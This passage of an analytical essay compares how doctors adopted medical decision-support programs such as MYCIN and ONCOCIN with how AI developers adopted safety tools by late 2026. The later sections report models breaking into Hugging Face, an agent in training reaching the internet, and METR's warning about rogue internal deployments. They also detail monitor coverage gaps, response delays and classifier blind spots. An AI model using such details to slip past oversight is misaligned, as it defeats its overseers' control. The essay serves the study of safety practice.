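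The experts accepted MYCIN's plans in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the plans of the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student's. MYCIN's plans also covered every treatable organism.

Eight experts each rated ten cases, giving 80 ratings per source. They accepted MYCIN's treatment plan in 52 ratings and the best Stanford specialist's in 50, which is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists but no evidence that it was better. The experts rejected even the top source's plans in more than a third of ratings, which suggests that specialists agreed little on treatment. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could therefore reasonably think that many experts would too.

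MYCIN never entered routine use, at Stanford or anywhere else. Its developers removed the medical knowledge and reused the rest as EMYCIN, a kit for building other expert systems.

### The general diagnostic programs

Programs that tried to cover all of internal medicine did less well. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as exercises. The cases had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. The program found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts whom the journal invited to discuss the cases found 35. A score of 25 is respectable for cases chosen because they were hard, but a hospital with good doctors would have had little reason to defer to the program.

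INTERNIST-1 ran on a large shared computer. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer, and its designers meant doctors to use it more for looking up information than for getting an authoritative diagnosis. By the early 1990s, QMR had several competitors. Eta Berner, George Webster and colleagues compared QMR, Iliad, Meditel and DXplain in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994).

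Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program, using the program's own vocabulary, and got a ranked list of possible diagnoses. They compared these lists with the correct diagnosis and with the experts' lists of reasonable possibilities.

The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had thought of. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but agreed were relevant. An editorial in the same journal gave the programs a grade of C.

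The study tested the programs alone, so it did not measure how well doctors would do when using them. Two extra ideas per case could help a doctor who is stuck, but they are much less useful in an ordinary clinic, where the doctor usually knows the answer already. Limited accuracy is therefore probably part of the reason few doctors adopted these programs, although it does not explain the low adoption of the Leeds program.

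QMR, Iliad and Meditel eventually left the market, but DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, outlasted them. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* describes DXplain's early distribution over a nationwide computer network. Its builders later licensed it to hospitals and medical schools. Pathfinder was also sold commercially as Intellipath, which pathologists used partly for teaching. Being on sale is only the first of the four levels of adoption, and none of these products became a normal part of how doctors diagnose patients.

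### Bayesian networks after 2012

By the 2010s, researchers had fast computers, electronic records and efficient algorithms for Bayesian networks, and they published thousands of papers on medical uses of these networks. If the earlier systems had gone unused mainly because of slow computers, crude scores and the need to type in findings, some of the newer networks should have reached the clinic.

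For *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2021) ran a keyword search that found 3,810 papers. They removed duplicates, papers published outside 2012 to 2018, and papers on unrelated subjects or other methods, which left 123. Two reviewers read each paper and recorded whether it showed the things a useful clinical tool would need.

| What the paper showed | Papers, out of 123 |
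|---|---|
| A clinical problem worth solving | 101 |
| Accuracy, tested in an accepted way | 94 |
| A model whose logic looked credible | 42 |
| An interface for its users | 12 |
| Accuracy on patients other than those used to build it | 6 |
| A small study of whether it might change decisions | 3 |
| A trial of its actual effect in practice | 0 |

The reviewers found no evidence that any of the networks was in clinical use. Most of the work had stopped about where the Leeds team was by the end of 1971, with a program that did well on its builders' own data. Few other groups could have taken the work further, because only seven papers printed all the probabilities needed to rebuild the network.

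The way networks were built had also changed. In 96 of the 123 papers, the probabilities came purely from data, with no expert in Nathwani's role. This saves the expert's time but may make the models less credible. Only eight of the 42 models that the reviewers found credible came entirely from data.

The finding of no clinical use is weaker than it looks. In 37 of the papers, researchers used the networks only to learn what is associated with a disease, not to reason about patients, so there was no reason to expect clinics to use them. Kyrimi and colleagues also had to judge adoption from the papers themselves, partly by overall impression, and researchers usually publish a new model before any hospital could have adopted it. The seven English districts provide better evidence because someone went back after a year and checked.

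*Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a later review of a different technology, covers 56 studies of machine learning in cancer care. The studies were selected for external validation, meaning that the models were tested on data from outside the original project. In 40 of them, researchers assessed the model's usefulness to clinicians by comparing its performance with that of clinicians. De Dombal's team made the same comparison in 1971, and it did not predict whether doctors would use the program.

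### Six barriers, mostly according to the builders

In a companion paper, Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, asked what was keeping the networks out of practice. They dropped seven of the 123 papers, mostly because these were purely about method, and went through the remaining 116, which describe 111 different systems. They noted every obstacle to adoption that the papers' authors mentioned and sorted them into six groups:

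- Inadequate data: records are incomplete, unstructured, or coded differently from one hospital to the next.
- Clinicians' resistance to new technology, including fears that it will disrupt their work or reduce their autonomy.
- Lack of clinical credibility, as when doctors find the model's logic implausible.
- Failure to demonstrate clinical impact: nobody has shown that the system changes what doctors do.
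- Poor predictive accuracy.
- No evidence that the model works on other groups of patients.

The barriers on this list are plausible, but the list doesn't show which of them kept doctors from using the systems. It records the barriers that authors chose to mention, and most of these authors were guessing, because nobody had yet tried to introduce the system they described. Kyrimi and colleagues report that authors rarely discussed barriers at all, and even more rarely connected one to a remedy. How often a barrier appears in such papers is therefore weak evidence of how much it matters in a hospital.

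People who build models tend to notice problems with models. Credibility, impact, accuracy and performance on other patients all concern how good the network is or how well that has been shown. Legal liability and payment have no groups of their own, and a computer scientist writing up an algorithm could easily overlook both.

The review also stops at 2018 and leaves out naive Bayes, so a program like the Leeds one would not have qualified. It could miss commercial systems that companies never described in journals. Kyrimi and colleagues cite Babylon, a British digital health company whose marketing suggested it used a very large Bayesian network.

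They think the gap between research and adoption very likely exists because researchers haven't thought hard enough about barriers and how to overcome them. Thinking about barriers may be necessary, but it wasn't enough for the Leeds program. De Dombal's team worried about implementation from the start. They designed the system so that doctors needed no knowledge of computers, left out findings that different doctors interpreted differently, and tested the program outside Leeds. Five of the seven districts still gave it up within a year.

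Much of the writing on why doctors did not use these systems is opinion from developers or commentators looking back. Hasman's explanation for the fate of the Leeds program is an example, though a plausible one. Clyma and Lancaster's interviews also recorded opinions, but from people who had been given the program and had seen their colleagues stop using it.

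## Which safety tools AI developers use as of late 2026

Hardly anyone has been able to check the use of safety tools inside AI developers the way interviewers checked the use of the Leeds program in seven health districts. The public evidence consists mostly of the companies' own publications, scorecards based largely on those publications, and a few reviews in which outsiders saw confidential information.

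On this evidence, the leading companies routinely test their models before release. Their monitoring of models used internally was less consistent, at least until the summer of 2026, even at a company that already had working monitors.

### Nine companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in the two domains most closely related to safety tools.

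| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The risk assessment grade is the more useful of the two for measuring uptake because it covers tests that companies have run rather than promised. Its six indicators include evaluations for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and testing by outsiders before release. Three companies do a moderate amount of this testing, and most of the others do little that outsiders can see.

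The existential safety grade is a much weaker measure of a company's monitors, because internal monitoring is only one of four indicators in that domain. The others are the company's long-term strategy, its own safety research and its support for safety research by others. A company with excellent monitors and no convincing strategy could still get a D.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall grades. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but a company that doesn't answer also gives the reviewers less to credit, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. The F grades are therefore decent evidence that a company discloses little, but weaker evidence that its staff do little safety work. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI may all have safety tools they have never described publicly.

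The evidence also stops a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with outside testers. They had also advised it to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model. So a company can lead in one kind of safety tool and have a serious gap in another, which a single grade for "safety" doesn't show.

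### Evaluations before release

Rao and colleagues describe pre-release evaluations as common by now. Many companies have also published policies that set out how they will test for severe risks and what protections they will add if they find them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the first policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

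A published policy doesn't show that staff follow it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that xAI's procedures don't link the decision to release a model to whether it crosses a danger threshold. In terms of Price and Lau's levels, xAI could run every test in its policy and still have no mechanism for acting on the results.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a clearer case of a company acting on an evaluation. In early August 2026, preliminary tests suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI extended its monitoring of the model and required its strictest security for all work on it. Much of that work paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold, meaning that, with suitable tools and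 access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company then had to add stronger safeguards before release.

Testing before release misses models that are never meant for release. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, but the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a separate research model of about the same size that OpenAI had no plans to release. No check tied to a release date would have caught it.

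OpenAI has since argued for moving the checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational and was still working on a framework for it, so in September it was still a proposal and not yet routine practice.

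### Shared test software

A company can build its tests with Inspect, a free program from the UK government's AI Security Institute, instead of writing all the software itself. Inspect supplies the parts that most evaluations have in common. A tester provides a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect runs the tasks, gives the model any tools it needs and keeps a log of each step. The tester can then run the same test on models from different companies.

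Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, builds on Inspect and automates more exploratory testing. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model acts as an auditor. It plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model calls, and probes the target's behavior over many turns. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. A researcher can test a suspicion this way much faster than by building a test by hand.

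Like EMYCIN, the expert-system kit derived from MYCIN, Inspect makes it easier to build something new, in this case tests, but someone else has to supply the content. It also avoids a problem the diagnostic programs had, since testers don't need a new format for each model. But the existence of free software like this shows only that developers can use it. Download counts don't show whether a company's staff run the tests on every new model, and a large developer may prefer private software that does the same job.

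### OpenAI's monitors before and after July 2026

OpenAI has published more about its internal monitoring than about most of its other safety tools, partly because the monitoring failed to cover the tests that went wrong. In March 2026 it described a monitor for the AI agents that its staff use for coding. The blogger miclchen summarises how it worked in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort, read each session's full history, including the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and finished within 30 minutes of the session's end. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly because some staff used unusual setups of their own.

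The 99.9% figure applied only to coding agents, though anyone who read it in the spring could easily have concluded that OpenAI monitored nearly everything its models did internally. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, and it did not cover the July tests of hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

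The table shows how the coverage changed.

| Time | What OpenAI says it monitored |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Just before the July incident | Mainly internal use of leading models and their main training runs, but not all work with tools |
| August 2026 | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so; from 7 August, everything Astra did with tools |
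| November 2026 | Everything its leading models do in research and internal use, and most of their use overall |

In the monitoring pipeline that OpenAI described in August, automated investigators follow up on the detectors' findings, using more computing power as a case escalates. They examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work.

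The stages save compute because the investigators, which use more compute than the detectors, need to read only what the detectors flag. The March monitor used a large model to read every session after it had ended. Detectors that run on every token can, at least in principle, flag a possible problem while the model is still working.

The first 30-minute period is a target for issuing an alert, and it starts when the system detects something. The second is a deadline for people to respond. If both took their full length, a model could keep working for an hour after the system first detected a problem, and for longer after the problem began. That may be fast enough to stop a slow intrusion, but it is much less likely to stop an agent that can copy a file in a second.

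OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it watches (inference is running a model to produce output). The share varies a good deal between kinds of training and evaluation. Constantin calls this a fifth of the machine, which is right only if the whole machine is doing monitored inference. If monitored inference takes up half of a company's computing power, the monitoring adds about 10% to the total. That is still a lot for a company that is short of chips, and OpenAI chose to commit that computing power only after an incident.

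### What changed by November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out how the company protects a model at each stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), describes the arrangements in detail. A model starts in research, moves to internal deployment, where staff use it for real work, and may then be released to the public. It must pass a safety review before each move.

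In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it thinks nobody can yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. It trains its leading models without an internet connection and constantly tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically pages security staff and stops the work.

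Isolation offers less protection once staff start to use a model, because the model then has access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behaviour before this step, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work to see what the model would do. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that cheats is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to do so. OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding assistant, to also use Auto-Review, which assesses risky actions and sends them back to the user.

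On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the agent's work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

This is an improvement on July, when no monitor was running on the tests. Staff used the monitor and acted on what it found. The delay came from the human response, which took about five times as long as the August rule allows for a likely breach of a critical boundary. It is unclear whether that rule applied, because the monitor may have given the alarm a lower priority.

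OpenAI has also built a central control system, the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. If the Control Room fails, the leading models stop. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and most of the delay in September may have come before that.

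All these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it fixed the problem, but some of the figures are unflattering, which makes them more believable. Much less is public about monitoring elsewhere. Anthropic has monitors for its internal agents, and a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 testing some of those monitors for weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with commitments on monitoring. Neither fact shows how much of each company's internal work is monitored, which OpenAI's experience suggests matters a great deal.

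### Safeguards on public products

Safeguards on public products are probably the most consistently used of these tools, because a filter on the company's servers runs on every request. A person using ChatGPT cannot skip it, whereas doctors had to choose to open MYCIN or the Leeds program.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses classifiers that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, including for its own staff. After release, AI agents and human reviewers also search for users who have got past the classifiers. They look for misuse in hacking or biology, attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, and misbehaviour by the model itself. This search is slower, but it can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter applied to a single request cannot. OpenAI also restricts some abilities to vetted users through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind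 for life scientists.

Other companies have comparable filters. The Future of Life Institute singles out Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check content against written rules, as a constructive effort. But its reviewers considered the industry's protections against the most serious risks quite inadequate. In the index's current harms domain, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Mistral failed. That domain also covers privacy, watermarks and military use, so the grades are only a rough guide to how well the filters work.

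### Reviews by outsiders

In the first half of 2026, METR ran a pilot that went further than any scorecard based on public documents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how they used the models in their own work. METR studied what the models could do, how they tended to behave and how the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

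METR was assessing risk, so the pilot doesn't include figures on how many staff used which tools. But METR would have struggled to reach its conclusion if it had found monitors that were sure to detect unauthorised agents. It reached that conclusion before the July incident became public, which makes it more impressive than a similar warning made afterwards.

The four companies in the pilot are also the top four in the Future of Life Institute's index. The best evidence from inside AI developers therefore covers the companies that already disclose the most. No comparable review exists for DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI.

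Outside review can also be narrower and more technical. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google didn't want to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the institute didn't want Google to see the test questions. Both sides first approved the code. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed area of Google's computers, and only the institute could decrypt and grade the results. This kept both the weights and the questions confidential, so Google could not have prepared the model for those questions. The method removes one reason for companies to refuse outside tests, but one pilot on a small model is far from routine use.

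Access for outside evaluators may become more common. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) notes that key companies have committed to letting these evaluators see their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. California's law on advanced AI also requires disclosure, but *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) stresses that the law lets companies design their own safety practices.

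Until such reviews are routine, public evidence can make safety tools look less or more widely used than they are. A company may keep quiet about a monitor so that attackers don't learn how it works. Or it may publish an impressive figure for one kind of work, as OpenAI did in March, and outsiders will assume that the figure is similar for its other work.

### Downstream developers

A downstream developer that pays to use a model on the maker's servers usually gets the maker's filters too, and the maker may also watch for misuse. A developer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers has to supply most of the safeguards itself.

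Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all publish models for others to download, and the Future of Life Institute gave all four failing grades for risk assessment. Developers who build on these models have the most safety work to do, and they therefore tend to have the least published testing to start from.

A study based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 86 suggests that developers who build on other people's models often have inadequate safety practices. This was especially true when they were choosing a model, which is when test results would help most. Most knew that these models can bring safety problems, such as biased output and leaks of private data, but they lacked concrete guidelines, and the documentation that came with models was often poor. The study relies on practitioners' accounts of their own work and does not count how often anyone ran a particular safety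 tool.

Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market of commercial and free tools for monitoring AI systems. Software teams have monitored their products for decades with automated tests and alerts that run throughout development, but Rao and colleagues note that these older methods cover only a small part of what an advanced AI system needs. An ordinary software monitor can show that a chatbot is online and answering quickly while the chatbot is giving out false claims or private data. So a small company that has only this kind of monitoring may well believe that it already monitors its AI system.

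### The barriers practitioners name

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao and colleagues collected the reasons why monitoring is hard from people who work on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The participants included model developers, companies that build on their models, providers of computing power and independent evaluators. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the papers' findings and the participants' remarks by theme. Five groups of barriers applied to every kind of monitoring:

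- Trusted methods and tools: best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are at an early stage.
- Visibility and transparency: companies share too little about data, the components of models and incidents.
- Pace of change.
- Organisational incentives and culture.
- Resources, including the difficulty of expanding systems quickly and of hiring people with the right skills.

Other barriers affect only some kinds of monitoring. For example, it is hard to keep complete logs when a system runs on many computers, and hard to recognise when a model is being deceptive. Participants also left basic questions open, such as who should do the monitoring, how often, and how much of it people should check by hand, and they repeatedly asked for more guidance.

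This list covers incentives, culture and money more fully than the one Kyrimi and colleagues drew from papers on medical Bayesian networks, probably because the workshops included both builders and people who have to run monitoring. Like theirs, it includes only what people chose to mention. It also uses "monitoring" in the broad official sense, so some of its barriers, such as those to checking whether a service is reliable, may not matter for a monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour.

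OpenAI's experience in 2026 lets us check the list against one large company. Pace of change fits the gap in July better than a lack of tools or resources does. The models' hacking ability had grown faster than the company's estimate of it, and staff had assigned the monitors according to that estimate. A lack of tools can't explain the gap, because OpenAI was already running monitors on other work. A lack of resources is a possible explanation, since its later system uses so much computing power, but OpenAI found that power within weeks once it thought the monitoring was necessary. For a small downstream developer, money and staff could easily be the main obstacles instead.

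## The time and money a tool costs its user

MYCIN's builders never put it into routine use, largely because they expected doctors to refuse to spend the time it required. The program worked, and the team could have tried it on the wards with little extra effort. But they write in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they "knew the program was likely to be unacceptable" for practical reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

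### A MYCIN consultation from the doctor's side

To consult MYCIN about giving a patient an antibiotic, a Stanford doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, usually 50 or 60. She had to type every answer, although the program corrected obvious spelling mistakes and accepted abbreviations. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers in the same building already held. MYCIN controlled the order of the questions, so she couldn't start with the facts she thought most important. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour, partly because MYCIN ran on a research computer that slowed down when many people were using it. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book on the MYCIN experiments, clinicians would rather phone a specialist and talk the case over.

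Adding medical knowledge to the program made this worse because it increased the number of questions. As a remedy, the team considered connecting MYCIN to the laboratory's computers, but decided that the expense made no sense for a research program, especially one on a machine that could not offer doctors a reliable service. A later program from the same group, PUFF, which interprets lung function tests, took its readings directly from the instruments.

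This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody asked doctors to use MYCIN in ordinary work, so they never rejected it. The builders also had other reasons to stop. Two of their infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford, funding to extend MYCIN's medical knowledge was hard to get, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to better designs.

### ONCOCIN replaced a form

ONCOCIN is a better test of the explanation, because the same group designed it to remove the burden. It advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans. Doctors in Stanford's oncology clinic already filled in a paper flow sheet at each of these patients' visits, and the team put that form on a screen.

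After examining a patient, the doctor went to a terminal and filled in a new column of the form using a 21-key pad. She could enter items in any order and leave most of them blank. While she typed, a second program worked out a treatment recommendation, which was generally ready when she finished. She could accept it or change it. The whole process took 5 to 7 minutes, and doctors needed half an hour of training.

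Those minutes replaced work on the paper form, so the program took little extra time. Some users then asked whether it could also write the progress note for the visit, which they otherwise had to dictate. The team added a printer to produce the notes, and this immediately made the system more attractive. For some visits, it may have saved time overall.

Other problems appeared only once doctors used the system. The first version annoyed them by interrupting with questions about facts that were not on the form. It also required a reason for trivial changes in dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The team moved the extra questions later in the form, made them optional, and let doctors make small dose changes without giving a reason.

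ONCOCIN went into use in May 1981, at first on three mornings a week. When the team described it a few years later, doctors were using it for Hodgkin's disease, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and breast cancer, but for so few patients that the team called it "still an exception to the daily routine". It was still in only one clinic, and the team expected to integrate it fully there within a few years and then take it to other hospitals.

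That clinic was also a favourable place to start. Its own oncologists had helped to design the program. A data manager trained the doctors, kept the records up to date and was available whenever the system was running, and the team considered this role crucial. The research assistants in the eight-hospital trial of the Leeds program had done similar work. Some of the work had therefore moved from the doctors to another employee, whom a hospital that wanted ONCOCIN would have had to pay. ONCOCIN is decent evidence that doctors will use a program that takes little of their time, but it doesn't show that such a program will spread.

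### Advice that appears by itself

By the early 2000s there were enough trials of decision support to look for patterns across systems. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, collected 70 randomised trials involving about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. They recorded whether each system had significantly improved clinical practice and which of 15 features it had. The systems succeeded in 68% of the trials, and four features independently predicted success:

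- The advice appeared automatically as part of the clinician's work.
- It appeared at the time and place of the decision.
- It recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient.
- A computer produced it.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 succeeded. Automatic advice had by far the strongest association with success. Systems that provided it succeeded 75% of the time, while those that clinicians had to seek out never succeeded. MYCIN would have belonged to the second group, because doctors had to go to a separate terminal to use it.

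The finding that no system succeeded when clinicians had to seek it out rests on very few systems. The 70 trials gave 71 comparisons, of which 48 were successes. If all 48 successes came from automatic systems, and 75% of automatic systems succeeded, there were about 64 automatic systems and only about seven that clinicians had to seek out.

Kawamoto and colleagues compared different programs in different hospitals, so the success of automatic advice may partly reflect other things those teams did well. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, objected that with only 23 failures, a test of 15 features could easily produce associations by chance. By a common rule of thumb, the test needed about 460 studies. They analysed a larger set of 162 trials, limited their main test to six features, and found that automatic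 advice no longer predicted success. Advice inside electronic records or ordering systems, which should be the most convenient kind, had 63% lower odds of success than advice delivered in other ways, possibly because doctors using those systems already saw many other alerts. Kawamoto later joined Fillmore, Rommel and colleagues in writing a warning about this kind of analysis, *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors* (2015).

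Trials that compare two versions of the same system avoid much of this difficulty. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* includes three trials that compared automatic advice with advice on request. Clinicians followed recommended practice more often when the advice came automatically, by a median of 22.2 percentage points. This was the largest effect of any feature in the review, but the reviewers had low certainty in it. Across all the features studied, they found little or no difference to patients' health.

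Automatic delivery probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found that only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible trials reported how often clinicians used the system. In those 55, clinicians used it on average 34.2% of the times they could have, even though 47 of the systems were part of software they already had, so they didn't need to find a separate terminal.

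Kouri and colleagues found that use was higher when the project had formally checked that the patient data the program needed were available and of good quality. This fits the experience with MYCIN, since doctors don't have to type in good data that are already in the record. Use was also higher when the project had dealt with obstacles to the recommended treatment that a more convenient program wouldn't remove, such as a drug's price being more than the patient could afford.

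The benefits have also been modest. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials and found that the systems increased the share of patients receiving the desired care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Results varied widely between trials, and the features that earlier reviews had linked to success did not explain the variation.

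Advice that appears automatically saves a doctor the trip to a terminal, but it can still take her time and attention. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 randomised trials, 14 of which tested AI systems for prediction or decision support. Ten of the 14 had positive results. In the other four, the AI's output often arrived as an alert that interrupted clinicians and required a response.

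### Programmers and the timing of a warning

A similar effect appears among programmers, whose work is closer to that of staff at an AI developer. Facebook built a tool called Infer that finds likely bugs by analysing code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that Infer at first checked the company's code overnight. Its team assigned the warnings to the programmers they thought best placed to fix them, but the programmers fixed almost none.

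The team then had Infer post its warnings as comments on a programmer's change during code review, when colleagues check the change before it joins the shared code. Programmers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported there. The analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same as before, so better advice can't explain the difference.

Distefano and colleagues give two reasons. A programmer who gets a warning about old code has to put aside her current task and remember how the old code works, whereas during code review she already has the change in mind. A warning during review also automatically reaches the right person, the one who just wrote the code. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the overnight version produced only a few dozen assigned warnings, but a jump from almost nothing to over 70% is too large to be chance. Facebook's programmers were also comfortable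 with computers, so the effect doesn't depend on doctors' dislike of typing.

For safety tools, this suggests that a report on a model's failures will have more effect if engineers get it while they are still working on that model than if it arrives in a batch of findings a month later. The Infer case is weaker evidence about whether a company will run the tests at all, since Facebook had already decided to run Infer.

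### Computing power at AI developers

Data entry is hardly a burden at an AI developer, and staff can mostly keep working while the tools run. But the company has to pay for computing power and engineers' time, accept some delay to its releases, and tolerate safeguards that block harmless requests.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example of the burden of running a safety tool. These models judge whether text is harmful, and Anthropic trains them on examples that another model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed from the start for protection that used little extra computing power, let users see an answer while the model was still writing it, and rarely refused legitimate requests. Their prototype gave priority to blocking harmful content and refused much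 more often than the later version.

In that later version, one classifier read the user's request. The other scored the answer at every token, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through. Both had to process a great deal of text, most of it harmless, and running the model with them took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone.

The next version saves most of this by checking in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that uses very little compute to check the model's internal activity in every exchange, and a more powerful classifier that examines only the exchanges the probe flags. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on cheaper hardware for running AI models, collects the published costs of this system and of similar ones at other companies.

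| Version | Extra computing power | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (January 2025) | 23.7% | Up by 0.38 percentage points on real Claude.ai traffic |
| Two-stage system (January 2026) | About 1% | 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of real traffic |

If a company needed 10,000 chips to answer its users, the 2025 version of the safeguard would have required about 2,370 more and the 2026 version about 100, a roughly 24-fold saving. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a 40-fold saving, but that is relative to another classifier the researchers built as a baseline, not to the 2025 system. The refusal figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an increase in all refusals and the other is the share of harmless requests refused, and they come from different models and periods. Still, the safeguard clearly became less expensive within a year,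 and a finance department might no longer notice its cost.

OpenAI saves computing power in a similar way. According to *Exstill*, it uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. But if the first stage misses something, the better classifier never assesses it, and a check that finishes after the user has read the answer can't block that answer. Anthropic says its two-stage system is nonetheless more robust than the one it replaced, so the company seems to have both saved computing power and improved robustness.

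Other safety tools remain expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, and that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass the cost on to customers.

A busy doctor could save an hour by not using MYCIN, but a researcher whose model runs under a compulsory monitor saves nothing by ignoring it, because the company pays for the computing power either way. Cost should therefore have little influence on individual staff and more on the managers who decide which work to monitor. We would expect companies to run cheap tools on everything and expensive ones only where managers see the most danger. OpenAI's coverage before July 2026 fit this pattern, but that is only weak support, because OpenAI attributes the gap in coverage to misjudging the risk,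 not to the price.

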